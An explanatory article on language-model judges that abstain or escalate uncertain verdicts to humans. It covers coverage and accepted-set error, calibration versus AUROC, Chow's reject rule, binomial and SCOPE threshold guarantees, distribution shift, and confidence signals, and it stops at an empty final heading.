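# AI judges that abstain or escalate to humans when they are unsure

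## What it means for an AI judge to abstain or escalate

A language-model judge is a model that gives a verdict on another model's output, such as which of two answers is better or whether a document supports a claim. Developers use these judges because there is more output than people can read. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with the example of a million pairs of answers, far more than human annotators could get through. In selective judging, the judge attaches a confidence to each verdict. The user keeps the high-confidence verdicts, and the remaining items either get no verdict (abstention) or go to a stronger model or a person (escalation).

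Suppose someone posts a long account of a quarrel with a landlord, and two models each summarise it in a sentence. The first summary is clumsy but mentions that the landlord kept the deposit. The second reads well but leaves the deposit out. The judge receives the post, both summaries and an instruction to pick the better one, and returns "first" with a probability of 0.72. The verdict counts as right if most human annotators also prefer the first summary, and wrong if they prefer the second. Since the judge's answer is "first" in both cases, the user has only the 0.72 to help them decide whether to trust it.

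A judge's average accuracy is little help in deciding which verdicts to escalate. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns label probabilities and no text, on 4,850 benchmark items. Its verdicts matched the benchmarks' labels a little under 89% of the time overall. But it was right on only 55.1% of the 214 items where its confidence was below 0.6, hardly better than a coin flip, and on 97.8% of the 2,332 items where its confidence was 1. Someone who knows only the average will trust the first group too much and may pay to recheck the second, where few verdicts are wrong.

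### Ten verdicts and a movable threshold

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a verdict is to be right. It is often the probability that the judge gives to the label it chose, so it cannot fall below 0.5 when the judge chooses between two answers. The user accepts a verdict if its confidence is at or above a threshold. Below the threshold, the judge can abstain, which leaves the item without a verdict, or escalate, which passes the item to a fallback (a stronger judge or a person) whose verdict replaces the first.

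Two rates describe the result. With q for the confidence and τ for the threshold:

- coverage = P(q ≥ τ), the share of items on which the user accepts the judge's verdict;
- accepted-set error = P(verdict ≠ reference label, given q ≥ τ), the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong.

The second rate, accepted-set error, is the share of accepted items that the judge gets wrong. If a judge accepts ten items out of a thousand and gets one wrong, its accepted-set error is 10%, regardless of how it would have done on the other 990.

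Here are ten invented verdicts, sorted by confidence. Each row shows what happens if the user sets the threshold at that row's confidence and so accepts that row and every row above it.

| Confidence | Matches the human label? | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Accepted-set error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | yes | 10% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 0.96 | yes | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 0.93 | yes | 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
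| 0.91 | yes | 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 0.86 | no | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.82 | yes | 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 0.75 | yes | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 0.68 | no | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| 0.60 | yes | 90% | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| 0.55 | no | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.98 to 0.55 raises coverage from 10% to 100% and the error rate from 0% to 30%. The error rate jumps whenever the lower threshold lets in a wrong verdict and falls gradually as it lets in correct ones. The same happens with real data, on a smaller scale.

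There are two ways to pick a row, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats as separate problems. One is to set a target error and find the threshold with the most coverage. A target of 15% gives a threshold of 0.75 and leaves three items for people. The other is to set a minimum coverage and find the threshold with the least error, which suits a team with limited annotator time. If the team can check six items out of ten, it can set the threshold at 0.91 and accept four verdicts with no errors.

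Ten items are too few to make either number reliable. One more mistake among the seven verdicts accepted at 0.75 would double the error rate to 29%. Methods that guarantee an error rate on future items therefore use a cautious upper bound calculated from the observed rate.

A similar pattern appears in real data. On Li and colleagues' 4,850 items, a threshold of 0.9 would accept 3,744 of JEV's verdicts, giving a coverage of 77% and an accepted-set error of 5.3%. JEV was wrong on almost a third of the 1,106 items below the threshold.

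How to read such figures depends on whether the judge abstains or escalates. If it abstains, the accepted verdicts are missing many of the hard items, so a win rate computed from them describes the easier part of the workload. If it escalates, every item gets a verdict, and the overall error is coverage times accepted-set error plus the escalated share times the fallback's error. At the table's 0.75 threshold, with a fallback that errs on one escalated item in ten, the overall error is 0.7 × 14.3% + 0.3 × 10%, or 13%. A paper that reports only the accepted-set error leaves out the fallback's errors.

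### Calibration and error ranking

"Good confidence" can mean two different things, and people mix them up constantly.

The first is calibration. A judge's confidence is calibrated if its values match observed accuracy, so that verdicts given 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin take the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that are right, ignoring the sign. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts in it:

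ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

An ECE of zero is perfect, but the result depends on the choice of bins, sometimes heavily. For the ten verdicts above, two bins of five verdicts each give an ECE of 0.10, while ten bins of width 0.1 give 0.20. Several of the narrow bins hold only one or two verdicts, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in those bins depends on a single outcome.

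The second meaning is error ranking, which is whether right verdicts get higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. At 0.5, confidence ranks verdicts no better than chance, and at 1, every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one. The table has seven right verdicts and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs. The right verdict has higher confidence in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81.

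A judge can do well on one measure and fail on the other. For example, two judges might each give ten verdicts and get seven right.

Judge A reports a confidence of 0.70 for every verdict and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated (ECE of 0). But its confidence scores can't separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.5). A threshold of 0.70 or lower accepts every verdict, with 30% error, and any higher threshold accepts none.

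Judge B attaches 0.99 to its seven right verdicts and 0.95 to its three wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.978 against an accuracy of 0.70, so its ECE is 0.28, which is very poor. But its AUROC is 1. Anyone with labels for these verdicts can set a threshold of 0.97, which keeps all seven right ones and drops all three wrong ones.

So choosing a threshold on labelled data depends on the ranking and doesn't require calibration. Rescaling Judge B's numbers in any way that keeps their order leaves the same sets of accepted verdicts available, at different thresholds. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) write about image classifiers that, for their purposes, an ideal confidence function only has to rank coherently, and its values need not be true probabilities. Li and colleagues likewise treat error ranking as the property that a routing gate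 needs. But a user of Judge B still needs the labels. Taking 0.95 at face value and setting the threshold at 0.9 would accept all ten verdicts, with six times the error that the numbers suggest.

In practice, better calibration can also come with worse ranking. Jung and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo compare summaries and used the probability of its chosen label as the confidence, which gave an ECE of 0.196 and an AUROC of 0.731. They then used the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo with a different confidence, averaged over five prompts that each contained examples of one human annotator's preferences. The calibration error (ECE) fell by more than three quarters, to 0.043, while the ranking (AUROC) got slightly worse, at 0.704. Both models are old now, but a user who compared the two set-ups by ECE alone would have picked the one that ranks its own errors less well.

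AUROC averages over the whole list of verdicts ranked by confidence, whereas a strict threshold uses only the top. In a long list, a few wrong verdicts with near-perfect confidence barely change the AUROC, but they can make a 1% target error unattainable. The risk-coverage curve, which plots the error among accepted verdicts against coverage, shows this directly.

### Chow's rule

A user who can quantify how bad mistakes are can set the threshold without labels. C. K. Chow, an IBM researcher working on character recognition, gave the method in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Rejected characters in Chow's setting were rescanned or inspected manually, which would now be called escalation.

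Let q be the probability that the verdict is right. Accepting it costs nothing if it is right and the full cost of an error if it is wrong, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − q) × C_error. Escalating costs C_escalate for certain. Accepting is the cheaper option, or at least no dearer, when

(1 − q) × C_error ≤ C_escalate

and therefore when

q ≥ 1 − C_escalate / C_error.

If an error carries a penalty of 10 and an escalation carries a penalty of 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. On the ten-verdict table, that means accepting four verdicts and escalating six, for a total penalty of 6. Accepting everything would give a penalty of 30 (three errors), and escalating everything would give 10.

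Chow's analysis also implies that with a threshold of 0.9, the error rate among accepted verdicts cannot exceed 10%, because each has at most a 10% chance of being wrong. The rate is usually well below 10%, since most accepted verdicts are comfortably above the threshold. As the threshold rises, each additional escalation is less likely to catch an error. Right at 0.9, sending ten more items to the fallback catches about one error and redoes nine correct verdicts. For a choice between two answers, q is never below 0.5, so a judge following the rule never escalates if an escalation is more than half as bad as an error.

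*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost that varies with the input. This is more realistic for judging than a fixed cost, because a person can compare two short chat replies in seconds but may need an afternoon to check two long programs.

The derivation makes two assumptions. One is that the fallback is always right, since the simple form includes a fixed cost for escalating but none for a wrong answer from the fallback. Human reviewers do make mistakes. If the fallback errs with probability e, escalating costs C_escalate + e × C_error. With C_error = 10 and C_escalate = 1, a 10% error rate lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, so items with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 are no longer worth escalating.

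The other assumption is that q is a true probability. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes Chow's solutions as belonging to the case where the underlying distributions are fully known, which they never are for a language model reading free text. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes. For Judge B, the rule's threshold of 0.9 accepts all ten verdicts at a cost of 30, when a threshold of 0.97 would have cost 3. Chow's rule therefore needs calibrated probabilities. A user with labelled verdicts can avoid the problem by trying each threshold and keeping the one with the lowest total cost, which again requires only a decent ranking.

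### From character readers to language-model judges

Chow had published an early form of the rule in 1957, and for decades researchers called the subject classification with a reject option. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey that literature in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* and separate two reasons to reject an item. The item may be ambiguous, so that the model cannot recover the right label from the information it has, or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data. Confidence taken from a judge's own output mainly helps identify ambiguous items. It may not drop when an item is novel, so a threshold chosen for one kind of task may not be reliable on another.

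El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the term "selective classification" and focused on the trade-off between coverage and risk, the average loss on accepted items. Geifman and El-Yaniv then applied the approach to deep neural networks. They objected that cost-based rules require costs that people often cannot state. When an autopilot can hand control back to the driver, for example, it is hard to say how many needless handovers would be as bad as one crash. Their algorithm instead lets the user choose a target error rate, then searches labelled data for a threshold that meets it with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it had to label all of them. With a 1% target, it labelled 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.9% of those.

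In 2024, Jung and colleagues extended the same construction to pairwise verdicts by language-model judges, chaining several judges from cheap to expensive. The formula is nearly unchanged, with a judge returning its verdict if its confidence reaches the threshold and nothing otherwise. The reference label is different, though. A CIFAR-10 label records a fact about a photograph, such as whether it shows a frog. For a pair of chatbot answers, Jung and colleagues count a verdict as right if it agrees with the majority of the human annotators, or with the only annotator where the dataset has just one. An "error" can therefore be a misreading by the judge or a vote with the minority on a question that split the annotators three to two.

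## Proofs that accepted verdicts will agree with humans

The error rate that a threshold shows on labelled verdicts is only an estimate of its error rate on new ones, so choosing the lowest threshold whose observed error is below the target doesn't guarantee that new verdicts will meet it. Jung and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4-turbo on pairs of summaries, aiming for at most 10% disagreement with the human majority. They randomly split the data 1,000 times into a calibration set, which they used to pick the threshold, and a test set. The accepted verdicts met the target in only 47.5% of the runs. This is roughly the expected result, because the method allows an observed error just below the target and leaves no margin for a calibration set that happens to contain unusually few errors.

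A proof must establish how much margin is enough. Besides the target error, α, the user supplies a failure probability, δ, which is the chance of drawing a calibration set so unrepresentative that the method picks a threshold with more error than α. Neither number depends on the judge. A proof of this kind should hold for a bad judge as well as a good one, with the bad judge accepting fewer items.

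### An upper bound from counting errors

In the simplest case, the user fixes a single threshold τ before seeing any data. Of the calibration items, n have confidence of at least τ, and the judge is wrong on k of them. The true accepted-set error, R(τ), is the judge's error rate over the whole population that these n items come from. If the items are independent draws from that population, k follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability R(τ).

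Jung and colleagues then compute the largest error rate that is still compatible with seeing so few errors:

R⁺(τ) = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

R⁺(τ) is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound. The true error exceeds it with probability at most δ. The threshold τ passes if R⁺(τ) is at most α.

A judge that is wrong 10% of the time gets n verdicts in a row right with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 10.9% for 21 verdicts and 9.8% for 22. So with α and δ both at 0.1, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted calibration items to pass, even if the judge is right on all of them. With δ still at 0.1, the minimum is 45 for a 5% target and 230 for a 1% target.

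These are accepted items, and the user has to label the rejected ones too. If the threshold accepts a fifth of all items, the user has to label about 1,150 items to get 230 accepted ones.

### Testing thresholds from strict to lax

The bound covers one threshold, but the user wants the lowest threshold that passes. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each would have to pass at a δ of 0.001, and the minimum number of items needed when there are no errors would rise from 22 to 66.

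Jung and colleagues avoid this with fixed-sequence testing, a method from clinical trial statistics that uses the full δ for each test. The user tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last threshold that passed.

Here is an invented calibration run with α and δ both set to 0.1. The fourth column gives the minimum number of accepted items needed to pass with the number of errors in that row.

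| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Accepted items needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 22 | passes |
| 0.90 | 70 | 2 | 52 | passes |
| 0.85 | 100 | 4 | 78 | passes |
| 0.80 | 125 | 8 | 128 | fails, search stops |
| 0.75 | 160 | 9 | 140 | not tested |

The user gets a threshold of 0.85. The threshold of 0.75 would have passed on its own, but the search never reaches it.

Theorem 1 of Jung and colleagues guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold this procedure chooses has a true error rate of at most α among accepted verdicts.

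The search tests thresholds in order and never skips one, so it can end at a threshold whose true error is above α only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test. Which threshold comes first depends on the judge and the population, not on the calibration set. By the binomial bound, it passes with probability at most δ, so the whole search fails with probability at most δ, however long the list is.

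Jung and colleagues prove that the bound holds at any single threshold, then apply it to the threshold that the search picked, which depends on the same data. Their proof leaves out the step that would justify this. Stopping the search at the first failure makes the bound valid for the chosen threshold, as long as the user writes down the list of thresholds before looking at the calibration set.

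Jung and colleagues suggest starting the list of thresholds at a value such as 0.999, which very few items may reach. If only five do, and the judge is right on all five, the upper bound on its error rate is still 37%. The first test then fails and the judge accepts nothing, even if it is excellent at a threshold of 0.95. Read literally, their formula also requires every threshold above the chosen one to pass, including those that accept no items and so can never pass. Their appendix has no rule for this. A simple fix is to start the list at a threshold, chosen in advance, that should accept comfortably more than 22 calibration items.

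### Extending the guarantee to a cascade

Jung and colleagues calibrate the judges in a cascade one at a time, starting with the cheapest judge on the full calibration set. They calibrate each later judge on the items the previous one abstained on. With m judges, each calibration uses a failure probability of δ/m.

The cascade's overall error rate is a weighted average of its judges' error rates, so it can't be higher than the worst of them. Each of the m judges has an error rate above α with probability at most δ/m, so the chance that any of them does is at most δ. With three judges and δ at 0.1, the limit for each judge is 0.033, which raises the minimum number of accepted items each judge needs, if it makes no errors on them, from 22 to 33.

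The proof has a possible gap here too, because it treats the items left for the second judge as a fresh sample. The first judge's threshold decides which items those are, and some of their labels helped set that threshold. Using separate calibration items for each judge would remove the doubt but require more labels. The effect looks small in practice, since the cascade met its target in 90% to 91% of runs in Jung and colleagues' replays on three datasets, with δ set to 0.1.

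The theorem covers only the verdicts that some judge in the chain accepts. If every judge abstains on an item, a person decides it, and the guarantee doesn't cover that decision.

### Two thresholds and a web search

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the binomial bound to a judge that gets a second try. The judge is given a trivia question and a model's answer, and decides from memory whether the answer is correct. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, the system runs a web search, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. If the uncertainty of the new verdict is above a second threshold, the judge abstains.

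The calibration pools both routes. For a pair of thresholds, it counts all accepted items and the errors among them, then computes one upper bound on the error rate. The proof shows that this bound is valid for any fixed pair because the item itself determines its route and verdict, so the errors among accepted items are still independent draws with a common error rate. The guarantee is weaker than that of Jung and colleagues' cascade in one respect, because it covers only the two routes combined. Verdicts reached after a search could be wrong more often than α if the direct ones are wrong rarely enough to compensate.

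The problem is again the search for thresholds. The system tries every pair of uncertainty values in the calibration data, up to a million pairs for 1,000 items, and keeps the pair with the most coverage. The argument that resolves this problem for Theorem 1 doesn't apply here, because the pairs have no natural order from strict to lax and the search doesn't stop at a failure.

Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and give a corrected version that divides δ by the number of pairs. For a 20% target and a δ of 0.05, a million pairs would raise the minimum number of accepted items, when none are errors, from 14 to 76. The effect on coverage depends on how close the judge is to the target. At the 20% target, coverage falls only from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA, an easy question set, but from 74% to 30% on the harder HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions.

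The paper's main results use the uncorrected thresholds. These seem to work, since the error among accepted verdicts, averaged over 100 splits, stayed at or below the target in every configuration. But the proof covers only the corrected thresholds. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is far too harsh because neighbouring pairs of thresholds accept nearly the same items, and they are probably right. A user who wants the proof without the correction could choose a single sequence of pairs in advance, loosening both thresholds together, then test the pairs in order and stop at the first failure.

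This study also defines "correct" differently. A small language model, rather than a human, labeled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, so the guarantee is about agreement with that model's labels.

### SCOPE and the budget of errors

The binomial bound is cautious, so fewer verdicts are accepted. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tried to accept more by offering a weaker guarantee. SCOPE is a conformal method, which means it uses labelled data to set a cut-off and relies on new items being like the labelled ones. The cut-off applies to an uncertainty score, so raising it accepts more items.

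For each calibration item, let S be 1 if the threshold accepts it and 0 otherwise, and let E be 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 otherwise. SCOPE assigns the item a loss of

L = S × (E − α)

With a 10% target (α = 0.1), L is −0.1 for an accepted right verdict, +0.9 for an accepted wrong one, and 0 for a rejected item. The population average of L is zero or less exactly when the error rate among accepted verdicts is at most α. This replaces a condition on a ratio, which is unstable when few items are accepted, with a condition on a sum.

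On the calibration set, SCOPE asks for a little more than zero:

Σ S × (E − α) ≤ −1

If the threshold accepts n items and k of them are wrong, the sum is k − αn, so the condition is the same as (k + 1)/n ≤ α. SCOPE therefore adds one imaginary error to the count before comparing the error rate with the target. It takes the largest threshold that satisfies the condition, or abstains on everything if none does. In the invented table above, SCOPE would go past 0.85 and accept at 0.75, where ten errors in 160 items is 6.3%.

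The two rules need very different amounts of evidence. These are the minimum numbers of accepted items for α = 0.1, with δ = 0.1 for the binomial rule:

| Errors among accepted items | Binomial rule | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 10 |
| 1 | 38 | 20 |
| 2 | 52 | 30 |
| 4 | 78 | 50 |
| 8 | 128 | 90 |

When none of the accepted items is an error, SCOPE needs 20 of them to meet a 5% error target, while the binomial rule needs 45. For a 1% target, SCOPE needs 100 and the binomial rule needs 230.

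SCOPE's requirements can be less strict because its theorem guarantees error control only on average over calibration sets. Suppose half of all possible calibration sets lead to a threshold with 5% error and the other half to one with 15%, with the same coverage. The average error is 10%, which satisfies SCOPE's guarantee for a 10% target. But half the users get more error than they specified, whereas the binomial rule with δ at 0.1 allows that for at most a tenth of them. Control on average may be enough for someone who calibrates hundreds of judges, but a team that calibrates one judge and relies on it for a year has more reason to accept the binomial rule's stricter requirements.

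A judge whose true error rate at some fixed threshold is exactly 10% has a 35% chance of getting ten verdicts in a row right, and a 45% chance of making eight or fewer errors in 90 verdicts. But its chance of passing under the binomial rule is at most 10%.

### A flaw in SCOPE's theorem

Theorem 2.1 in *SCOPE* states that, for any judge, the accepted-set error averaged over calibration sets and new items is at most α. This can't be right as stated, because there is a simple counterexample.

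If a judge is wrong on 12% of items at every level of confidence and the target is 10%, no threshold meets the target, so the only correct response is to abstain on everything. But SCOPE accepts some verdicts whenever the ten most confident ones in the calibration set are all right. This happens with probability 0.88¹⁰, or 28%, and SCOPE also accepts some verdicts after other lucky runs. Whenever it accepts anything, 12% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. The calibration sets on which it abstains don't lower that average, because they contribute no accepted verdicts. The accepted-set error is therefore 12%, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 10%.

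No rule that ever accepts a verdict could meet SCOPE's guarantee for this judge. The binomial rule can accept verdicts without violating its own guarantee only because that guarantee allows a probability of failure. It would accept verdicts from this judge for at most one calibration set in ten.

The error in the February 2026 preprint's proof is in the step that uses exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration items and the new item together leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This step equates the expected loss on the new item with the expected average loss over all n + 1 items at the chosen threshold. That would follow if all n + 1 items were used equally to choose the threshold, but SCOPE uses only the n calibration items, so the threshold fits them better than it fits the new one. The proof also requires the calibration sum to be −1 or less, but the sum is 0 when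 SCOPE abstains on everything.

Conformal risk control, the general method that SCOPE builds on, handles the first problem by requiring a loss that never increases as the threshold tightens. SCOPE's loss can rise or fall, because tightening may remove a right verdict or a wrong one. Badshah and colleagues note that a threshold can satisfy the condition when a stricter one doesn't. They choose the largest threshold that satisfies it, but their proof doesn't address the stricter thresholds that fail.

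*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) meets the requirement by bounding a different quantity. Its gate ships, withholds or escalates each output, and in the simplest case the guarantee limits the share of all items that are both shipped and wrong. That share shrinks as the gate tightens, but a limit on it is not a limit on the error rate among accepted items. With a 10% limit, a judge could accept a fifth of the items and be wrong on half of those.

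SCOPE is still a sensible way to aim at a target error, though the binomial rule is the better choice for a user who needs a proof. Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on three benchmarks with four judges, splitting 2,000 items in half 1,000 times for each. At a 10% target, the average accepted-set error was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every case. The judges' confidence scores were informative and the calibration sets held 1,000 labels, so thresholds that met the target existed. But with an average so close to the limit, many of the individual splits must have exceeded it.

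### When new items differ from the calibration set

Both constructions assume that the calibration items resemble the ones the judge will evaluate later. The binomial bound requires independent draws from the same population, and SCOPE's theorem requires exchangeability, which is slightly weaker. Both conditions fail in many ordinary situations, such as when the models under evaluation change, users start asking about something else, or the provider updates the judge. A developer may also train a model against the judge, which pushes the model's outputs towards errors the judge misses. The items within the calibration set can also be dependent on each other. Ten pairs of answers to each of 50 questions hold less information than 500 independent pairs, so a binomial bound that treats them as independent will be too optimistic.

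Jung and colleagues tested one such change. They divided the models in Chatbot Arena, a collection of real user conversations with pairs of chatbots, into two non-overlapping groups, calibrated on one group's answers and tested on the other's. The accepted verdicts met the target in more than 90% of 1,000 runs at each of five target levels. At 85% agreement, coverage was 55%, compared with 63% when the calibration and test answers came from the same models. This result is encouraging, but the test was mild because the two groups were a random division of one pool of models, and the questions and voters came from the same platform.

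Web results change too, so a threshold calibrated on one month's search results might not suit the next month's. For *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches on two question sets about three months later. The top results had changed a lot, with an average overlap of 0.30 on one set and 0.24 on the other, where 1 would mean identical lists. The old thresholds still kept the average error below the target at all five levels. The new pages were of about the same quality as the old ones.

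The guarantees also apply only to the average error, which can hide a high error rate in a subgroup. Suppose a judge accepts 1,000 verdicts, 900 on chat replies with 5% error and 100 on computer code with 50% error. The overall error is 9.5%, so a guarantee of at most 10% holds, but the judge is no better than a coin flip for comparing coding models. If code later grows to 30% of the accepted items, the overall error rises to 18.5%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

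The remedy is to calibrate each group separately. This requires more labels because every group needs its own 22 error-free accepted items at the 10% level. If there are ten groups and the user wants all of them to meet the target at once with 90% probability, δ is 0.01 for each, and the minimum rises to 44 items per group.

### Does confidence have to track disagreement?

Jung and colleagues search from strict thresholds to lax ones because, they observe, the error rate tends to rise as the threshold falls. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) object that the guarantee relies on this property, called monotonicity, and that real judges violate it. They plot human agreement against two measures of GPT-4's confidence, the probability of its chosen label and the average over prompts with different annotators' preferences. Agreement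 does not rise steadily with confidence in either plot.

They also reran the method with newer judges and a target of 85% agreement. With δ at 0.1, at least 90% of runs should succeed. These are the success rates for a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, over 1,000 random splits:

| Dataset | Averaged annotator prompts (Jung and colleagues' confidence) | Learned confidence (Jin and colleagues) |
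|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR summaries | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% |

The rates for HH-RLHF, a set of paired answers labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, are far below what the theorem guarantees. But non-monotonic error is unlikely to be the cause, because the guarantee doesn't require monotonicity. Fixed-sequence testing goes through the thresholds in order and stops at the first failure, so it can choose a threshold whose true error is too high only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test. How the error changes after that threshold makes no difference.

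A failure of monotonicity reduces coverage. In the invented table, the observed error is 6.4% at a threshold of 0.80 and 5.6% at 0.75. The search stops at 0.80 and misses the 60 additional items it could have accepted at 0.75. A user who ignores the stopping rule and takes the lowest threshold that passes anywhere on the list gets those items back but loses the guarantee. The guarantee is lost even if the error rises steadily as the threshold falls, because every bad threshold on the list then has its own chance to pass.

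Jin and colleagues' results fit this reading. Their clearest example of a non-monotone curve is Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena with the averaged prompts. The cascade that starts with the same judge, on the same dataset and with the same kind of confidence, succeeded in 90.2% of runs, as the theorem guarantees.

Something else must explain the HH-RLHF results. Part of the shortfall may be noise in the test sets, since a threshold that meets the target can still miss it on a small sample. If the test set had as many accepted items as the calibration set, a measured success rate of about 80% would be unsurprising. But noise can't explain a rate of 46.9%, and it certainly can't explain the result with plain label probabilities as the confidence, where the same cascade accepted 58.6% of HH-RLHF items and missed the target in all 1,000 runs. With random splits, thresholds chosen by an exact binomial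 test should almost never miss the target in every run. Either the calibration and test sets differed in some way, or the thresholds didn't come from the procedure in Theorem 1.

Jin and colleagues' remedy is still useful, for a different reason. They run the judge with many sets of example preferences and feed the resulting probabilities to a small neural network. They train the network to assign higher confidence, by at least some margin, to verdicts that match the human label than to verdicts that don't. A larger margin separates the two groups more clearly but is harder to achieve, so the margin is adjusted during training. This requires about 3,000 training examples per dataset, on top of the 500 items for calibration.

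They prove a bound for this network too, on the probability that it ranks a wrong verdict above a right one. This bound doesn't limit the error rate among accepted verdicts. In their experiments, the learned confidence had the best AUROC in every setting they report. With Qwen2.5-72B on HH-RLHF, for example, it reached 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the averaged prompts. In the cascade above, coverage rose by two to six percentage points on all four datasets. A better ranking lets the search go further down the list before it reaches a threshold that fails.

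## Measurements of how well judges know when they are wrong

If a judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether its verdicts are correct, a soundly chosen threshold still meets its error target but accepts very few verdicts. The choice of confidence signal therefore determines how many cases the judge can handle without a human, and researchers have tested at least seven signals on language-model judges.

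### How each signal is computed

Label probability takes the least computation. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so if the judge answers with one letter, the probabilities of "A" and "B", rescaled to sum to one, give both the verdict and its confidence in a single pass. This requires an interface that returns token probabilities, and fewer models now have one. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what the large providers offer. OpenAI returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o but returns only five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never had it for Claude. Label probability is also less informative when a judge reasons in writing before it answers, because the reasoning usually settles the verdict and the probability of the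 final letter is then often close to 1, even if the question was hard.

Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, works with any model. The judge is prompted to write a number next to its verdict, or a probability for each label. Models tend to reuse a few round numbers, which leaves many verdicts with the same confidence.

Agreement across samples is measured by asking the judge the same question several times with random sampling switched on. The confidence is the share of samples that give the most common verdict. With two labels and ten samples, the confidence can take only six values, from 0.5 to 1, and the method costs ten times as much as one call. A judge that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.

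Simulated Annotators, the signal that Jung and colleagues introduced, varies the prompt instead. Each of N prompts contains K examples of one human annotator's preferences, and the confidence is the highest average label probability:

confidence = max over labels y of (1/N) × Σ p(y | item, examples from annotator j)

If five prompts give the first answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the verdict is "first" with a confidence of 0.66.

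Two-order averaging targets position bias, the tendency of a judge to prefer whichever answer it sees first (or second). Badshah and colleagues use it in SCOPE under the name Bidirectional Preference Entropy. The judge sees the pair in both orders, and p_fwd and p_rev are the probabilities it gives to the same answer, A, in each. Then

p̄ = ½ × (p_fwd + p_rev)

uncertainty = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

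In the example of the two summaries of the landlord quarrel, the judge gives the clumsy summary 0.72 when it comes first. If the judge gives the fluent summary 0.60 when that one comes first, the clumsy one gets 0.40. Averaging the two orders still favors the clumsy summary, but confidence drops from 0.72 to 0.56, and the uncertainty is 0.686, just under the maximum of 0.693. If the judge had given the clumsy summary 0.72 in both orders, confidence would have stayed at 0.72, with an uncertainty of 0.593.

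With two labels, entropy falls as the larger of p̄ and 1 − p̄ rises. Both measures therefore rank the items in the same order, and the benefit comes from the averaging.

Probes estimate a judge's confidence from its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally at each token. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compute the confidence as a weighted sum of the entries in the last token's hidden state. They choose the weights that minimise the Brier score on labelled verdicts. This score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one).

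Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, use an even simpler calculation. For each possible verdict c, they average the hidden states of the items where the judge answered c and was right, then subtract the average for the items where it answered c and was wrong. The difference is a direction:

v_c = mean(h | verdict c, right) − mean(h | verdict c, wrong)

A new verdict's score is the cosine similarity between its hidden state and that direction. Both methods require labelled verdicts and access to the model's internals, so they can't be used with most commercial judges.

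Finally, developers can train a model specifically to produce confidence estimates. Jin and colleagues feed the outputs of many simulated-annotator prompts to a small network. More drastically, developers can train the whole judge this way. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that TypeSafe trains JEV with reinforcement learning that scores its probabilities against outcomes rather than human preferences, though the details are proprietary.

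### Simulated Annotators against simpler signals

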